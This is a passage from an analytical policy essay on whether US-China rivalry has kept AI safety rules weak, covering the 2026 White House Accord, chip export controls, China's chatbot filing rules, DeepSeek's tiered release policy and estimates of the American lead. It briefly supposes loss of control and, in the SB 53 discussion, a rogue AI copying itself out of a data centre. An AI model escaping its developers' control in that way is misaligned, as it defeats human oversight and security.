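Democrats took up the call. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, wanted "decisive action" to slow the pace of development, though neither he nor Johnson offered concrete steps. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went furthest with their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI, pause the development of advanced systems and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). Congress has not passed the bill, but this is weak evidence about the effect of rivalry with China, because such a sweeping bill, introduced by members of the minority party weeks before an election, would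 have had little chance anyway.

### An accord without penalties

On 29 September, 17 days after Amodei's essay, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight.

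Trump called the agreement "morally binding" (Webindia123, *Trump signs "morally binding" agreement on Super Intelligence with tech czars*, 2026). Basu (2026) sums up its terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

In early December the companies agreed on dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists what each of them has to do:

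- By 31 December 2026, set up an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

The Accord sets no date for the auditors to finish, and a company that missed every deadline would break no federal law. But the Accord calls for an outside auditor, which California's law doesn't. Whether that makes it stricter in practice depends on what the auditors are allowed to see and whether anyone publishes what they find.

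Rivalry with China doesn't explain the timing of the Accord very well. China was no less a competitor on 29 September than on 13 September, when Trump was dismissing the warnings. Between those dates, several of the industry's best-known leaders backed a slowdown, and the midterm elections drew closer. Ortutay and Sanders report that by the end of the month most adults thought AI was developing too fast, and 67 percent disapproved of Trump's handling of it.

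China is not the obvious reason the Accord is voluntary, either. At the signing, Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). Many Republicans take this view of government's role even in industries where China hardly matters. The White House may yet change course, since Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that officials were considering giving the Accord legal force.

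In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed a federal law for frontier developers with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on using AI to build better AI, and measures to pace the frontier as a whole. Under the speed limit, a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor. Axios reported that Sacks also called this plan "regulatory capture".

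Michael Parekh's *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (2026) reports that Anthropic's own waiting period is only 14 days, although the company has also delayed part of its next model's training by at least six weeks. A critic can take the short wait as a sign that Anthropic wants its rivals to share a burden it won't carry alone. But a company that sincerely wanted to slow down and feared being overtaken would do the same, so we can't determine Anthropic's motive from the 14-day wait.

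The proposal also shows how the race argument could weaken rules less visibly, by leading advocates of regulation to ask for less before any official has to reject stronger rules. Amodei opposes a pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

### What each explanation would lead us to expect

Four explanations for weak federal rules are plausible, and they predict different things:

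- If rivalry with China were the main cause, presidents of both parties should have kept rules light. Washington should also have tightened export controls and looked for limits that China would share.
- If party ideology were, policy should have changed sharply when Trump replaced Biden.
- If industry pressure were, policy should have moved toward what companies asked for.
- If federalism and a deadlocked Congress were, there should be no federal safety law under either party, while some states passed their own.

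The change of president is the strongest evidence that party ideology has kept the rules weak. Biden's administration was worried enough about China to impose chip controls in 2022 and extend them twice, yet it also required companies to share safety test results. Its national security memorandum of October 2024 aimed for both American leadership and safe development, according to AGORA's summary, *National Security Memorandum on AI*. Keegan McBride of the Oxford Internet Institute called Vance's speech in Paris "a 180-degree turnaround".

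But the rivalry was not quite the same under both presidents. Chinese models came much closer to American ones around the time Trump took office, so Biden had more room to be cautious. A comparison within Trump's term would avoid this problem, since federal oversight increased somewhat in June 2026, but observers disagree about whether the gap was narrowing or widening. Hajdari thought China was catching up in the first half of the year, which would mean that oversight grew as the threat did, the opposite of what the race argument implies. Sheehan thought American companies had regained some of their advantage over the previous year, in which case the White House may have felt it had time to spare.

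The contrast between the presidents is also smaller than it looks. Biden too relied heavily on voluntary commitments from companies, and Congress passed no safety law for frontier models under either president. The United States imposed few duties on social media for two decades, and rivalry with China is not needed to explain that. Congressional deadlock therefore explains much of the missing legislation, and most of the binding rules that exist were possible because states can act on their own.

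### Export controls that moved both ways

The Trump administration was inconsistent about selling China the chips that frontier models need, which suggests that staying ahead of China was not Washington's main aim. In April 2025 it stopped Nvidia from selling its H20 chip in China without a licence, but in July it let sales resume. It later approved sales of the H200, a much more powerful chip.

The Next Web describes unusual conditions on the H200 sales. Nvidia may send China at most half as many of the chips as it sells in the United States, an American laboratory must check each shipment, and buyers must certify that they won't use the chips for military purposes. A quarter of the revenue passes through the United States government. By the time of Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, ten Chinese buyers had clearance, but hardly any chips had arrived.

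Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, said that giving China such technology "threatens our lead in the AI race". According to a highly critical report from the Senate Banking Committee, Trump approved Nvidia's sales despite the concerns of senior national security officials. The administration was willing to risk some of the country's lead for these sales, even though it wouldn't do so for a 90-day voluntary review. This is more consistent with industry pressure than with fear of China.

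Sacks defines winning as a world that runs on American technology. By that definition, selling chips to China helps the United States win, because it keeps Chinese developers dependent on Nvidia. The argument may be right, but it makes the rivalry explanation very hard to test. Banning a chip and selling it would both count as competing with China, so neither could show that something else was driving policy.

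Industry pressure also does not easily explain the events of September 2026, because the industry was divided. The heads of several leading labs asked for a slower pace, and Trump turned them down. Huang, who sells chips to all of them, thought the risks were overblown, and so did Sacks. The White House has tended to side with chipmakers and investors when they disagreed with the labs, though it gave all of them a voluntary agreement that they were willing to sign.

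### Would Washington accept limits that bind China too?

If a government keeps its AI rules light only because its rival might do the same, its situation resembles a stag hunt, a game in which each side does best by cooperating, but only if the other cooperates too. That government should welcome a deal that restrains both countries.

Until late 2026 the Trump administration showed little interest in international agreements on AI. It refused to sign the Paris declaration, although China had signed. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. At the Beijing summit in May 2026, the two governments discussed a regular dialogue on AI risk but signed no text on it. Xi's visit to Washington that September went a little further, producing a hotline for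 reporting AI incidents.

The administration had reasons for reluctance that fit the race argument. The Paris declaration was not binding, and an agreement with China is worth little if neither side can inspect the other's labs. But officials who saw China's behaviour as the only obstacle to stricter rules would presumably have tried harder to verify it. Kratsios objected to global control of AI in principle, which is closer to Vance's objection to domestic regulation than to the race argument.

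### How much of the restraint is due to China?

Rivalry with China probably explains less of the restraint than Trump's statements suggest. Without it, Trump would very likely still have repealed Biden's order, because Republicans had promised to do so for other reasons, and Congress would probably still have passed no law. The race with China was the main public argument for preempting state AI laws, but the Senate rejected preemption, and the frontier-model laws in California and New York remain in place.

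The rivalry had more influence on decisions that Trump could make alone and that were already close. The cut from 90 days to 30 is the only case in which Trump stopped a stricter text, naming China as the reason, and a weaker one replaced it within two weeks. Even in that case, investors had lobbied for the change.

Rivalry with China may have had a larger effect than the public record shows. Officials don't usually explain why they never drafted a rule, and they can drop a proposal early because they expect the argument against it. Internal papers on the discarded idea of compulsory review could show whether this happened. If officials wanted it and gave it up because of China, rivalry would explain why the federal safety rule is voluntary rather than binding.

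## Has rivalry with the United States kept Chinese AI rules weak?

China controls what chatbots tell the public much more strictly than the United States does, but it has few binding rules against the most serious dangers of frontier models, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Competition with the United States probably softened the main chatbot rules in 2023, and it is one reason Beijing lets companies give powerful models away. It is much less clear that competition explains the missing safety rules.

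### How a company gets permission to launch a chatbot

Suppose a company in Hangzhou has trained its own model and wants to offer it to the Chinese public as a chatbot. Under rules in force since August 2023, it must first file the model with the Cyberspace Administration of China:

1. The company tests the model itself. According to a compliance guide from Tech Jack Solutions, it needs at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, 500 prompts that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. It also needs a list of at least 10,000 keywords for filtering.
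2. It applies through the regulator's local office. The filing describes how the company manages risks, protects data, moderates content and keeps people in charge of the system, as Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) explains.
3. Officials test the model directly, usually over several rounds. ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* contrasts this with China's older register of algorithms, which is largely a formality.
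4. If the model passes, the company may launch the chatbot and must display its filing number to users.

A company whose model fails must fix it and put it through more testing before it can lawfully open the service. Chambers also reports tougher enforcement in 2026 against services that skipped the filing. Once a chatbot is running, regulators can order corrections or suspend it. A business that only builds an app on someone else's approved model can instead register with the local office, which is easier.

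CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated an early version of the standard behind these tests. Some of the risks the standard lists, such as biased algorithms and leaked personal data, also concern regulators in other countries. Others relate to censorship, and the standard covers how a model should answer questions about Chinese history and the political system.

The pass mark of 90 percent may be high enough for censorship, but it is too low for a test of catastrophic misuse, such as whether a model gives instructions for making a pathogen. If a model gave an unacceptable answer one time in ten, and its mistakes were independent, someone who asked ten questions would have a 65 percent chance of getting at least one such answer.

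### The binding rules since 2022

Sheehan counts more than half a dozen binding national regulations on AI. Chinese officials describe their method as "small, fast, flexible". Each regulation deals with one problem and reuses tools from earlier ones, and technical standards fill in the details. The main measures are these:

| Measure | In force | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | March 2022 | Companies register algorithms that could sway public opinion and let users switch off personalised recommendations |
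| "Deep synthesis" (deepfakes) | January 2023 | Companies label misleading fakes and tell users to get consent before altering someone's face or voice |
| Generative AI | August 2023 | Companies use lawful training data, prevent banned content and file public services before launch |
| Labelling | September 2025 | AI-generated content carries a visible label and a hidden one in the file's metadata |
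| Revised Cybersecurity Law | January 2026 | The state supports AI development and strengthens oversight of risks |
| Ethics review (trial) | Issued April 2026 | Institutions review the ethics of their own AI projects |
| AI companions | Finalised in 2026 | Companies remind users to take breaks, protect children and assess the service's safety |

The companion rules are the most detailed of the recent ones. A service must remind people after two hours of continuous use and may not obstruct them when they try to leave, according to the University of Cologne. It needs a security assessment at launch, and again if it reaches a million registered users. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* adds that children under 14 need a parent's consent and that nobody may offer minors a virtual partner. (Concordia AI is a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety.)

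The Cybersecurity Law is weaker than its place in the table might suggest, because its new article on AI creates no binding duties for developers (Concordia AI, *AI Safety in China #23*).

### Rules about loss of control, hacking and biological weapons

Hardly any of these duties are safety rules of the kind Americans debate. The 31 risks in the pre-launch tests concern the content of a model's answers. A company could pass these tests without showing that its model would stay under human control or refuse to help a skilled hacker.

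Most of China's measures against such dangers are voluntary. In September 2025 two bodies under the Cyberspace Administration released version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework. The Carnegie Endowment notes that it isn't binding but may foreshadow technical standards and perhaps regulations. The framework's more than 30 measures include a way to return to an earlier version of a model during development, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. The same month, the committee that writes many of China's AI standards issued guidelines for responding to AI emergencies.

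Official interest has grown quickly since then. In late 2025 a major state-affiliated think tank still ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely to happen soon (Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*). By July 2026 Xi Jinping was calling for measures to "forestall loss of control", as quoted in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). That memo selects encouraging statements, because MIRI, an American institute that campaigns against building superintelligence, compiled it to show that China would cooperate. But Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2026) also records a September warning from China's AI regulator about loss of control and biological risks, and a third version of the framework in the same month.

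Some companies have gone further than the law. On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a policy on four dangers: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. DeepSeek releases its models as open weights, meaning that anyone can download the files and run the model. The safeguards on DeepSeek's own servers don't come with those files, so the company tests each model without them before an open release. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策*, describes how it then sorts the model into one of three tiers for each danger:

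- **L1:** The model is less capable than the best open-weight model. DeepSeek may release the weights once the model passes the relevant safety tests.
- **L2:** It matches or beats the best open-weight model but not the best closed ones. It needs further risk analysis, strict safeguards and approval from an internal ethics committee.
- **L3:** It matches or beats the best models of any kind. The committee may approve an open release only if tests show a wide margin between the remaining risk and DeepSeek's red lines.

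These tiers depend on what competitors have already released. If another company published an open model that was very good at hacking, a slightly weaker DeepSeek model could drop from L2 to L1 without becoming any safer. DeepSeek could argue that releasing a model weaker than one already public adds little danger. But if many companies reasoned this way, each approved L2 release would raise the level at which the next company's model needed special approval.

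Moonshot AI, another Chinese lab, applied a similar standard in October. It removed hacking-related data from the training of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model because it did not want to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026). Moonshot gave up capability despite fierce competition, but no law obliges it to do so again, and Liu doubts that companies will always keep such promises when safety conflicts with profit.

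### Did rivalry loosen the rules?

The generative AI regulation is the best evidence that China has loosened its AI rules. The Cyberspace Administration published a strict draft in April 2023, then issued a milder final version with six other agencies that July.

| | Draft, April 2023 | Final version, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Generated content must be true and accurate | Companies take effective measures to improve accuracy |
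| Research | No exemption | Exempts models that nobody offers to the public in China |
| Banned output | Retrain the model within three months to prevent a repeat | Act promptly, with no fixed deadline for retraining |
| Fines | Up to 100,000 yuan in some cases | None of its own; existing laws apply |

Taken literally, the draft's accuracy rule would have banned every chatbot at the time, because they all made things up. The research exemption mattered even more for competition, because it let labs train and study models without seeking permission.

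The timing fits the idea that rivalry was a cause. ChatGPT appeared a month after the American chip controls of October 2022. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) calls the two events "dual shocks" to Chinese developers. The final regulation also added chips to the technologies in which it encouraged domestic innovation.

There are other explanations, however. China's economy was struggling to recover from its Covid lockdowns, and Chinese companies and scholars had criticised the draft as unworkable. Regulators also soften drafts on subjects that have little to do with the United States. Concordia AI reports that they relaxed several requirements in the companion rules too, while making the protection of children stricter. Some of the change in 2023 may therefore have been the ordinary result of asking companies for comments.

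Regulators relaxed duties that would have burdened research but kept the filing requirement and the controls on political content. If rivalry influenced the rules, it made them easier to comply with without changing their main purpose.

China's lack of a general AI law is weaker evidence. The government put such a law on its legislative agenda in 2023, and at least three groups of scholars have since written model versions. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* reports that China still has no unified law and prefers a "small-incision" approach, with separate rules for particular technologies and risks. Officials may have put off the law to protect developers, but they issued rules on labels, ethics and AI companions in the meantime, which suggests they did not aim to leave companies alone. The technology also changes every few months, which is a good reason to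 avoid one large law.

American chip controls clearly affected China's support for industry. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told a House committee that they sent "shockwaves" through the Chinese state and made self-sufficiency in chips a priority (*Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D* (2026)). But a government can subsidize chipmakers and still have strict safety rules, so this doesn't show that Beijing weakened any.

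Rivalry may matter more for what Beijing has chosen not to restrict, such as open-weight models. These are the hardest AI models to control after release, because the developer can't withdraw them or watch how people use them. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* describes China's support for them as a hedge against American limits on computing power. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models?* partly explains this support by noting that labs short of chips struggle to serve users and train new models at the same time, while anyone can run an open model on their own machines. Open models also undercut expensive American ones.

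If the Chinese government had cared less about competing with the United States, it might have restricted open weights earlier. It might also have chosen not to restrict them, since Chinese start-ups have their own reasons to release them, such as attracting investors and talent.

### The export controls proposed in October 2026

China keeps a list of technologies that companies may not export, and a longer list of those they may export only under restrictions. On 16 October 2026 two ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) calls this Beijing's latest move to limit transfers of tools it considers vital to security and to competition with Washington. The commerce ministry described the proposal as routine and not directed at any country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls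 on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026).

The draft would ban exports of three kinds of AI technology in particular:

- the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data
- AI agents designed for defence and critical infrastructure
- AI that generates and modifies malware

China could restrict exports of AI models that have at least 2 trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) or certain world-leading capabilities. *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (Chan Ho-Him, 2026) names Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max as above the size threshold.

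The export controls in the October draft have wide exemptions. Foreigners could still use any Chinese model through a website, an app or a programming interface. Technology that is already public is exempt, and open-source exports would get simpler licences. In July, Reuters reported talks between officials and large companies about restricting overseas access to the most advanced models, so the draft was milder than it might have been.

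The commerce ministry gave safety as one reason for the measures, which it said would help ensure that AI "remains under human control". The malware ban fits that aim. Letting foreigners use a model online while restricting the export of its weights also makes sense for safety, because a company can block dangerous requests when the model runs on its own servers.

But the same distinction also protects trade secrets, and "world-leading" is a strange criterion for danger. A model that ranks tenth in the world could help a terrorist as much as the top model of a year earlier. The draft also regulates transfers abroad but adds no tests for models that stay in China. The draft looks more like protection of national assets with some safety rules attached.

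Rivalry therefore seems to have made Chinese policy stricter here, though mostly at the border. The White House similarly used export law to block two Anthropic models in June 2026. Neither government had a general safety law for frontier models, and both restricted who could get them.

The controls may have little effect on open models. Exporters have had to register certain transfers since the day the rules were proposed, although the final version is still pending. Within a week, DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese lab, had registered to release models openly, according to a social media account linked to state television (*China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026)). Concordia AI also concluded that the controls were "not the end of open weight".

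Rivalry also made an earlier domestic technical standard stricter. CSET points out that an October 2023 draft had no supply-chain security check on the hardware behind generative AI models, and that officials later added one. The check reminded companies reliant on American chips that Washington could cut them off.

### Domestic aims or the gap with the United States?

Most of China's AI rules have domestic origins. The Carnegie Endowment traced the regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes to the Communist Party's long-standing worries about online content. Mid-level officials, academics, journalists and researchers at technology companies then argued over the details. Both regulations were finished before ChatGPT came out, and neither has much to do with the United States. The same is true of rules that protect children from AI companions.

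The Carnegie Endowment's *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* gives more weight to the rivalry. It argues that policy has moved in cycles between control and growth, because leaders tighten control when they feel confident about China's technology and economy relative to other countries' and give companies more room when they feel behind.

The years up to 2025 fit this pattern well. China was confident in 2021 and 2022 and wrote strict rules. In 2023 it felt it had fallen behind and softened one rule. After DeepSeek's success in early 2025, regulators introduced compulsory labels and then the companion rules.

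The year 2026 is harder to fit into the cycle because observers disagree about whether China was catching up or falling back. The theory also concerns leaders' beliefs, which outsiders mostly infer from policy. If a new rule counts as proof of confidence, the theory can explain any rule. Internal government documents, or statements about China's position made before a rule appeared, would allow a fairer test.

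The two accounts can both be right. Domestic politics explains why Beijing regulates chatbots at all and why it won't give up control of political content, while the gap with the United States better explains how much regulators are willing to burden developers.

Both accounts can explain the lack of binding rules on loss of control without rivalry. The think tank that ranked the danger low did so because it thought it unlikely any time soon, and a government that believes this has little reason to regulate even without a competitor. Trump gave a similar reason when he rejected a slowdown.

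China's response to that proposed slowdown is some evidence against the idea that only fear of American labs holds Beijing back. One of China's seven most senior leaders warned at Davos in early 2025 about unrestrained competition in AI (Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025)). Yet when Amodei proposed slowing down in September 2026, the foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering", and state media called it a "Cold War playbook" (Lee (2026), in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*). Neither government agreed to any slowdown when Xi visited Washington later that month.

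Beijing had reason to be suspicious, because Amodei's plan kept the chip controls and gave democracies the first say. China's response to a proposal that treated both countries equally would reveal more about what it would accept.

### Have the rules slowed Chinese labs?

China's 2023 regulation held some companies back at first. The Carnegie Endowment reported that some waited months for approval and others gave up on generative AI. But Sheehan notes that China's best models were already far behind when the regulation took effect, and that the leading Chinese labs then largely caught up while obeying it. He attributes this not to the rules but to researchers, engineering and capital, which he considers more important than regulation, and to years of meetings with companies that taught officials to test models more sensibly.

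The regulator's figures show no sign of a blockage in approvals. The number of approved generative AI services rose from 302 at the end of 2024 to 748 a year later, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). By June 2026 it had reached 988 (AppInChina's *What is China’s AIGC Filing?*). Approvals averaged about 40 a month in the first half of 2026, slightly more than in 2025. These totals exclude failed applications and don't show how long the successful ones took.

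Labs can also keep training while they wait for approval, so a delay loses them customers and feedback more than research time. Kyle Chan told Congress that the constraints on Chinese labs are computing power and capital.

None of this proves that the rules didn't slow Chinese labs. The labs might have caught up sooner without them, and nobody can observe what would have happened. Comparing when each lab finished a model with when its chatbot opened to the Chinese public would give a better estimate of the delay. But that would still miss the companies that left generative AI in 2023, which were probably less able to withstand the wait than Alibaba was.

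## Would stricter American rules let China overtake the United States?

The safety rules that American states have passed so far almost certainly would not let China overtake the United States. Testing, reporting and audits probably delay a leading lab by a few days, and most estimates put the American lead at four to nine months. A law that made labs wait 60 to 90 days before using each new model to help build the next might erase half of that lead or more. A year-long pause would erase all of it, unless China slowed down too.

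### How large the American lead is

A lead in months is the time Chinese developers take to match what American models could already do. To measure it, researchers must first put models that took different tests on one scale. The US government's testing centre, CAISI (2026), has used a method called item response theory, which estimates how able each model is and how difficult each task is from the pattern of successes and failures. In its simplest form,

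chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time, and a model whose ability is one point higher solves it 73 percent of the time. Researchers can use this scale to find when an American model first matched the best Chinese one.

Epoch AI, a research group, also combines many tests into one index. The Decoder reports that Britain's AI Security Institute has estimated the gap between open-weight models and the frontier. Other estimates are partly personal judgments, including those in *On Kimi K3*, by the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, and the Hoover Institution's *America and China*, by Dan Wang.

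| Estimate | What it compares | American lead |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best American and Chinese models since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the frontier, April 2026 | About 8 months |
| British institute, in The Decoder | Open-weight models and the frontier | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 in early 2025 |
| Mowshowitz | Kimi K3 and the best closed models, July 2026 | At least 4 months, probably 6 |
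| Hoover Institution | American and Chinese labs, November 2026 | 6 to 9 months |

The size of America's lead depends on the skill. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, beat the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI in tests of front-end coding (building the visible part of websites and apps), according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that China had "caught up in frontier AI", as Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* reports. But the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found the model well below the leading ones at hacking. Someone who fears Chinese power should probably care more about the hacking result.

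It is also unclear whether the gap is growing. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the difference in performance at around 3 percent and called it the lowest on record. The Chinese state owns the newspaper. A percentage can also make a gap look small, since a model that scores 97 percent on a test makes half as many mistakes as one that scores 94 percent. Seven weeks later, Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) reported that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind.

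The American advantage in computing power is much larger. Wang puts it at about seven to one, and *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts it at nine to one. The gap between individual labs is even wider. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese labs MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

The Astral Codex Ten blog post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that a tenfold advantage in computing power should give a lead of one to two years. The measured lead is shorter, so Chinese labs must be making up some of the difference in other ways. Kyle Chan (2026) told Congress that the likely ways include more efficient models, smuggled chips, computers rented abroad and copying from American models.

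### What testing and audits cost

Few people have tried to estimate what safety rules would cost a frontier lab. The Astral Codex Ten post guesses that two nonprofits that test models for dangerous abilities have annual budgets of $5 million and $15 million, and it allows $25 million for a large company to do the same work. It estimates that training GPT-6 would cost at least $25 billion, so the tests would add about 0.1% to the cost.

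People at AI labs told the blog's author that paperwork, staff time and delay would matter more than the tests, and suggested 1 percent of training costs for duties like those in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. The post adds perhaps another 1 percent for outside audits and for technology that verifies where chips are. These are informal guesses, but they would have to be very wrong to change the answer. If a tenfold advantage in computing power is worth 12 to 24 months, a 2 percent rise in costs is worth three to six days:

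time lost = (12 to 24 months) × log₁₀(1.02) ≈ 0.1 to 0.2 months

If the true cost were ten times higher, at 20 percent, the same formula would give a loss of one to two months. That would be serious, but the United States would still be ahead.

Some safety rules might even lengthen America's lead. SB 53 makes developers disclose how they protect unreleased models from theft, and a model that is hard for a rogue AI to copy out of a data centre is also hard for a spy to steal. Astral Codex Ten argues that rules on the use of AI are a bigger danger to American competitiveness. Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, for example, affects schools, hospitals and small businesses that can't spread the cost over a multibillion-dollar training run, and China is most likely to win at putting AI to use.

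### What a 60 to 90 day wait would cost

The speed limit that Amodei proposed in November 2026 is much more demanding, and a government agency could extend the wait beyond 60 to 90 days.

If all progress stopped during a single wait, the United States would lose about 29 to 43 percent of a seven-month lead, or half to three quarters of a four-month lead.

But progress would not stop, because researchers could keep working with the previous model. They would lose only the extra speed that the new one would have given them. If the new model makes research r times as fast as the old one does, then

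delay = wait × (1 − 1/r)

The table applies this to a wait that every generation of models must go through. It assumes that Chinese labs keep their present pace and that the delays add up.

| Research speed with the new model | Delay from a 60-day wait | Delay from a 90-day wait | Generations before a seven-month lead is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times as fast | 12 days | 18 days | 12 to 18 |
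| 2 times as fast | 30 days | 45 days | 5 to 7 |
| 10 times as fast | 54 days | 81 days | 3 to 4 |

The wait therefore sets American labs back only a little while AI is just an assistant, but much more once AI does most of the research. Amodei thinks this is also when labs most need to slow down, so the rule can't be effective without setting them back a lot.

The forecasting group AI Futures Project reached a similar result with a more detailed model. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that a 60 to 90 day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. These are medians with wide uncertainty. The group assumed that the wait would begin in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement. Amodei's version covers only much stronger models, so the real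 delay could be shorter.

Even the longer delay would leave the United States at least two months ahead if its current lead is seven months, but it could let China draw level or move slightly ahead if the lead is only four.

Lifland also estimates the effect of Anthropic's voluntary measures. A 14-day wait, kept up throughout the period when AI is taking over AI research, would delay the same two milestones by about two and four weeks respectively. Postponing one training run by six weeks would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods in the meantime. The group thinks this is a slight underestimate.

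Comparing months of delay with months of lead is imprecise because AI models improve more in some months than in others. Mowshowitz remarks that "the months are denser now", meaning that models improve more in each month than they used to. A two-month lead in 2027 could therefore be a larger difference in ability than a six-month lead was in 2024.

### Chips, copying and other things that move the gap

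Selling chips to China could reduce the American lead far more than safety tests would. Astral Codex Ten cites projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, of how much computing power each country would add in 2026. The United States would add 31 times as much as China if no chips were smuggled and about 10 times as much with smuggling at its usual rate, but large legal sales of advanced chips could lower the ratio to about 2. If safety tests raised training costs by 2 percent, a tenfold advantage would fall to 9.8. The blog therefore calls it odd that Sacks opposes safety rules because of China but has worked to loosen export controls.

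Chan thinks export controls have slowed Chinese labs in the short run but may speed up the growth of China's own chip industry. Nvidia had at least 90 percent of the Chinese market for AI chips before 2023, but by 2025 Chinese companies had 41 percent. Huawei expected to make 750,000 of its latest chips in 2026. A Chinese chip is still much weaker than an Nvidia chip, and China's factories lack the best chipmaking machines, so Chan expects the controls to slow China but not stop it.

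Copying is harder to measure. In distillation, a developer trains its model on the answers of a better one, which is cheaper than working everything out itself. Anthropic has accused several Chinese labs, including DeepSeek, of doing this on a large scale, and in July 2026 it said the practice was rapidly closing the gap (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping it. Chan agrees the campaigns are serious but says they can't fully explain China's progress, since Chinese labs also publish real innovations that American researchers recognize.

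To the extent that Chinese labs copy American ones, rules that slow American labs would slow Chinese labs too. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) separates capabilities that China develops itself from those it gets from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips, spying and other routes. It argues that the important question is how large the gap would be if American labs slowed down.

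If American labs worked at half speed for a year while Chinese labs continued at full speed, the Chinese labs would gain six months on them. But if half of Chinese progress depended on American progress, Chinese labs would slow to three-quarters speed and gain only three months. mtslive's *America First* predicts an effect of this kind, and argues that a slower American pace would probably slow open models in other countries too.

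Amodei's waiting period would not necessarily reduce copying by Chinese developers. It restricts a lab's internal use of a new model, but the lab could still sell access during the wait. Chinese developers could then learn from the model's answers before the lab was allowed to use it for research. A rule that delayed the release would hold back the copiers too, but it would also delay the lab's income.

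Open-weight releases limit how much a lead can improve safety. Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best open models have been four months behind the best closed ones on average. If an American lab spends three months making a model refuse to help with cyberattacks, a model of similar ability that anyone can modify may appear a month later. Those three months could still help if software companies used them to fix flaws in their products.

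China has an advantage in energy. It produced 31.7 percent of the world's electricity in 2023, more than double the American output, according to CSIS. Cheap power can't make up for missing chips, but it would help China use them quickly if it got them. In the United States, resistance to data centres may threaten the lead more than safety rules do. UBS thought 30 percent of new capacity for 2028 was at risk. If total American computing power ended up 30 percent lower because of this resistance, a nine-to-one advantage would shrink to about six to one.

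The United States still has the advantage in talent, partly because it has more chips. Wang says that many Chinese researchers move there for higher pay and access to far more computing power. A rule that slowed American labs somewhat would hardly change that, though hostility to Chinese researchers might.

### Should the United States keep its lead or spend it?

Sacks thinks every month of the American lead counts. The best argument for this view is that AI has begun to speed up AI research, so a small lead could grow quickly. If the first country to fully automate this research then improves its models several times faster than its rival, a rival that gets there two months later could end up years behind. On this view, the United States should not give up even a month, because nobody knows which month will be decisive. Amodei accepts part of the argument, which is one reason for rejecting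 a pause.

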